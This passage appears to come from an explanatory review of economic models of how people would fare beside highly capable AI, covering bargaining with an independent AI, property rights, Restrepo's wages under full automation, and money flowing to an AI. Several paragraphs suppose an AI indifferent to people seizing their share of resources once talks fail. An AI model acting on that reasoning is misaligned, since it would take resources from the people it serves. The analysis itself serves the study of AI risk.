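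If human productivity rose as fast as the AI's capability, so that *s* = 40 when κ = 100, the minimum α would stay at 0.80 instead of rising to 0.98. Growth might make the share of resources needed to support people so small that an AI would hardly notice it, but an AI that didn't care about people at all would still gain by taking that share. Yudkowsky made the same point about sunlight in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*.

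Some biological partnerships last even though the partners are very unequal, such as the one between cells and the mitochondria that supply their energy. They tend to last because the stronger partner still needs the weaker one or controls its reproduction, as farmers do with livestock. *Monocercomonoides*, a single-celled organism, lost its mitochondria after acquiring another way to do their work.

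### Could the law protect people instead?

In the model, an independent AI could use all the resources if talks failed, apart from any damage people could do. Secure property rights would change this. Suppose people own everything, the law protects their ownership, and an AI with κ = 10 and θ = 1 gets nothing without a deal. People could keep 30% of the resources and hand over the rest in return for help that makes their share four times as productive. Their payoff would rise from 0.63 to 0.70, and the AI's from 0 to 7.

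A deal would leave both sides better off than no deal, even though the AI would neither need human labour nor care about people. In the model, *c* would be very high, because the AI would lose everything if talks failed. Mohseni would not call the deal a mutualism, because the AI would do even better if it had the resources and people were gone.

Mohseni's main reply is that someone has to enforce the law against the AI. If the enforcer is another AI, people depend on that AI's care for them. If the AI enforces the law on itself, that is a form of alignment. The contracts that AI rights would allow also stop working once the AI has nothing to gain from trade. If AI remains a tool, people depend on the care of whoever controls it.

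### Wages after full automation

In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) studies how artificial general intelligence would affect wages in a competitive economy. He assumes that computers can eventually do all valuable work and the supply of computing power keeps growing. In his model, computers take over all the work essential for growth, while people may keep some of the rest, such as hospitality or live performance.

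As in Noah Smith's argument, wages do not fall to zero, because computing power is always scarce. If the computing power needed to replace an hour of someone's work could otherwise produce $30 worth of goods, that person can earn up to $30 an hour. More computing power would not raise this limit, but technical progress that made all computing more productive would.

Labour's share of total income therefore tends to zero. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs up to 10¹⁸ operations per second and that the world's computers might one day perform 10⁵⁴. Ten billion people would together contribute up to 10²⁸ operations per second, or one part in 10²⁶ of the total.

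Even so, Restrepo proves that total wages would be at least as high as before any automation. If 1 per cent of workers moved to a zone without AI and produced things the old way, they would produce 1 per cent of what the old economy did. An efficient economy would employ them outside the zone only if their work there was worth at least as much, so their wages can't be lower than before.

The proof assumes that labour and computing power are the only scarce resources. If production also needs land and energy, the zone has to compete with the AI economy for them. Restrepo replies that wages plus income from land and other scarce resources would still rise, and that people own those resources. In the bargaining model, people lose nothing when talks fail if the zone keeps all its land and energy. Restrepo's optimism about wages and Mohseni's pessimism about bargains therefore come largely from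 different assumptions about what people could keep.

In *Discussion*, a published response, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) point out that the proof compares full automation with none. Workers in today's partly automated economy might still lose from further automation, since wages have tended to fall when machines took over workers' most expert tasks. The owners of AI might also gain enough political power to pay workers less than their work is worth.

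### How far AI still depends on people

AI still depends on people to build and maintain the chip factories, power stations and data centres it needs. For that dependence to end, AI would have to do all the work that people do, and robots would have to run the whole supply chain for computing.

Cost also protects some human work. In October 2025, Thompson and colleagues wrote that AI would cost orders of magnitude more than people for many tasks. They cited an estimate that people would remain cheaper for decades in many tasks that computer vision could already do, even if the cost of automation halved every year. AI has become much cheaper and more capable since then, so these figures probably overstate how long people will remain cheaper.

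### When buying from an AI drains wealth from people

People can also lose bargaining power through ordinary purchases. *Adopting AI Technologies without Traps* (Yang, Mudireddy and colleagues, 2026) describes an economy with two people, one AI and a single unit of money. At each step, whoever holds the money spends it. The table gives the buyer's benefit from each purchase.

| Buyer | From the first person | From the second person | From the AI |
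|---|---|---|---|
| First person | – | 5 | 100 |
| Second person | 100 | – | 80 |
| AI | 30 | 30 | 1,000 |

The AI benefits most from spending money on its own services, so money it receives never returns to the people. If the first person buys from the AI, they get 100 once and nothing afterwards. If the two people keep buying from each other, the first person gets 5 every second step, which is worth 5/(1 − γ²) in total, where γ is the discount factor. This is more than 100 if γ is above about 0.975. Patient people therefore never buy from the AI, and its existence leaves them no better or worse off.

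Less patient people do worse as a group. With γ = 0.9, the first person prefers the AI's 100 to the 26 they would get from trading with the second person. But that trade would have been worth about 474 to the second person, who now gets nothing. The purchase is voluntary and benefits both the buyer and the AI, but the second person has no say in it.

Cai, Lu and colleagues (2026) had already studied long-run trade between two such agents in *Artificial Superintelligence May be Useless*. They proved that, in any equilibrium, neither agent buys from the other unless each at least doubles its marginal utility by buying. Roughly, two agents who always buy from each other each hold the money only half the time, so each purchase has to be worth twice as much.

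In the three-agent example, the drain of money from people to the AI depends on the money supply being fixed and the AI having almost no use for what people sell. The money would flow back if people's work were worth 2,000 or more to the AI, at least twice as much as its own services, and the AI could count on them to buy from it again at the next step. Money could also return through taxes or shares in the company that owns the AI. The AI in this model sells only things to consume, but a tool that made people more productive might earn them more than it cost.
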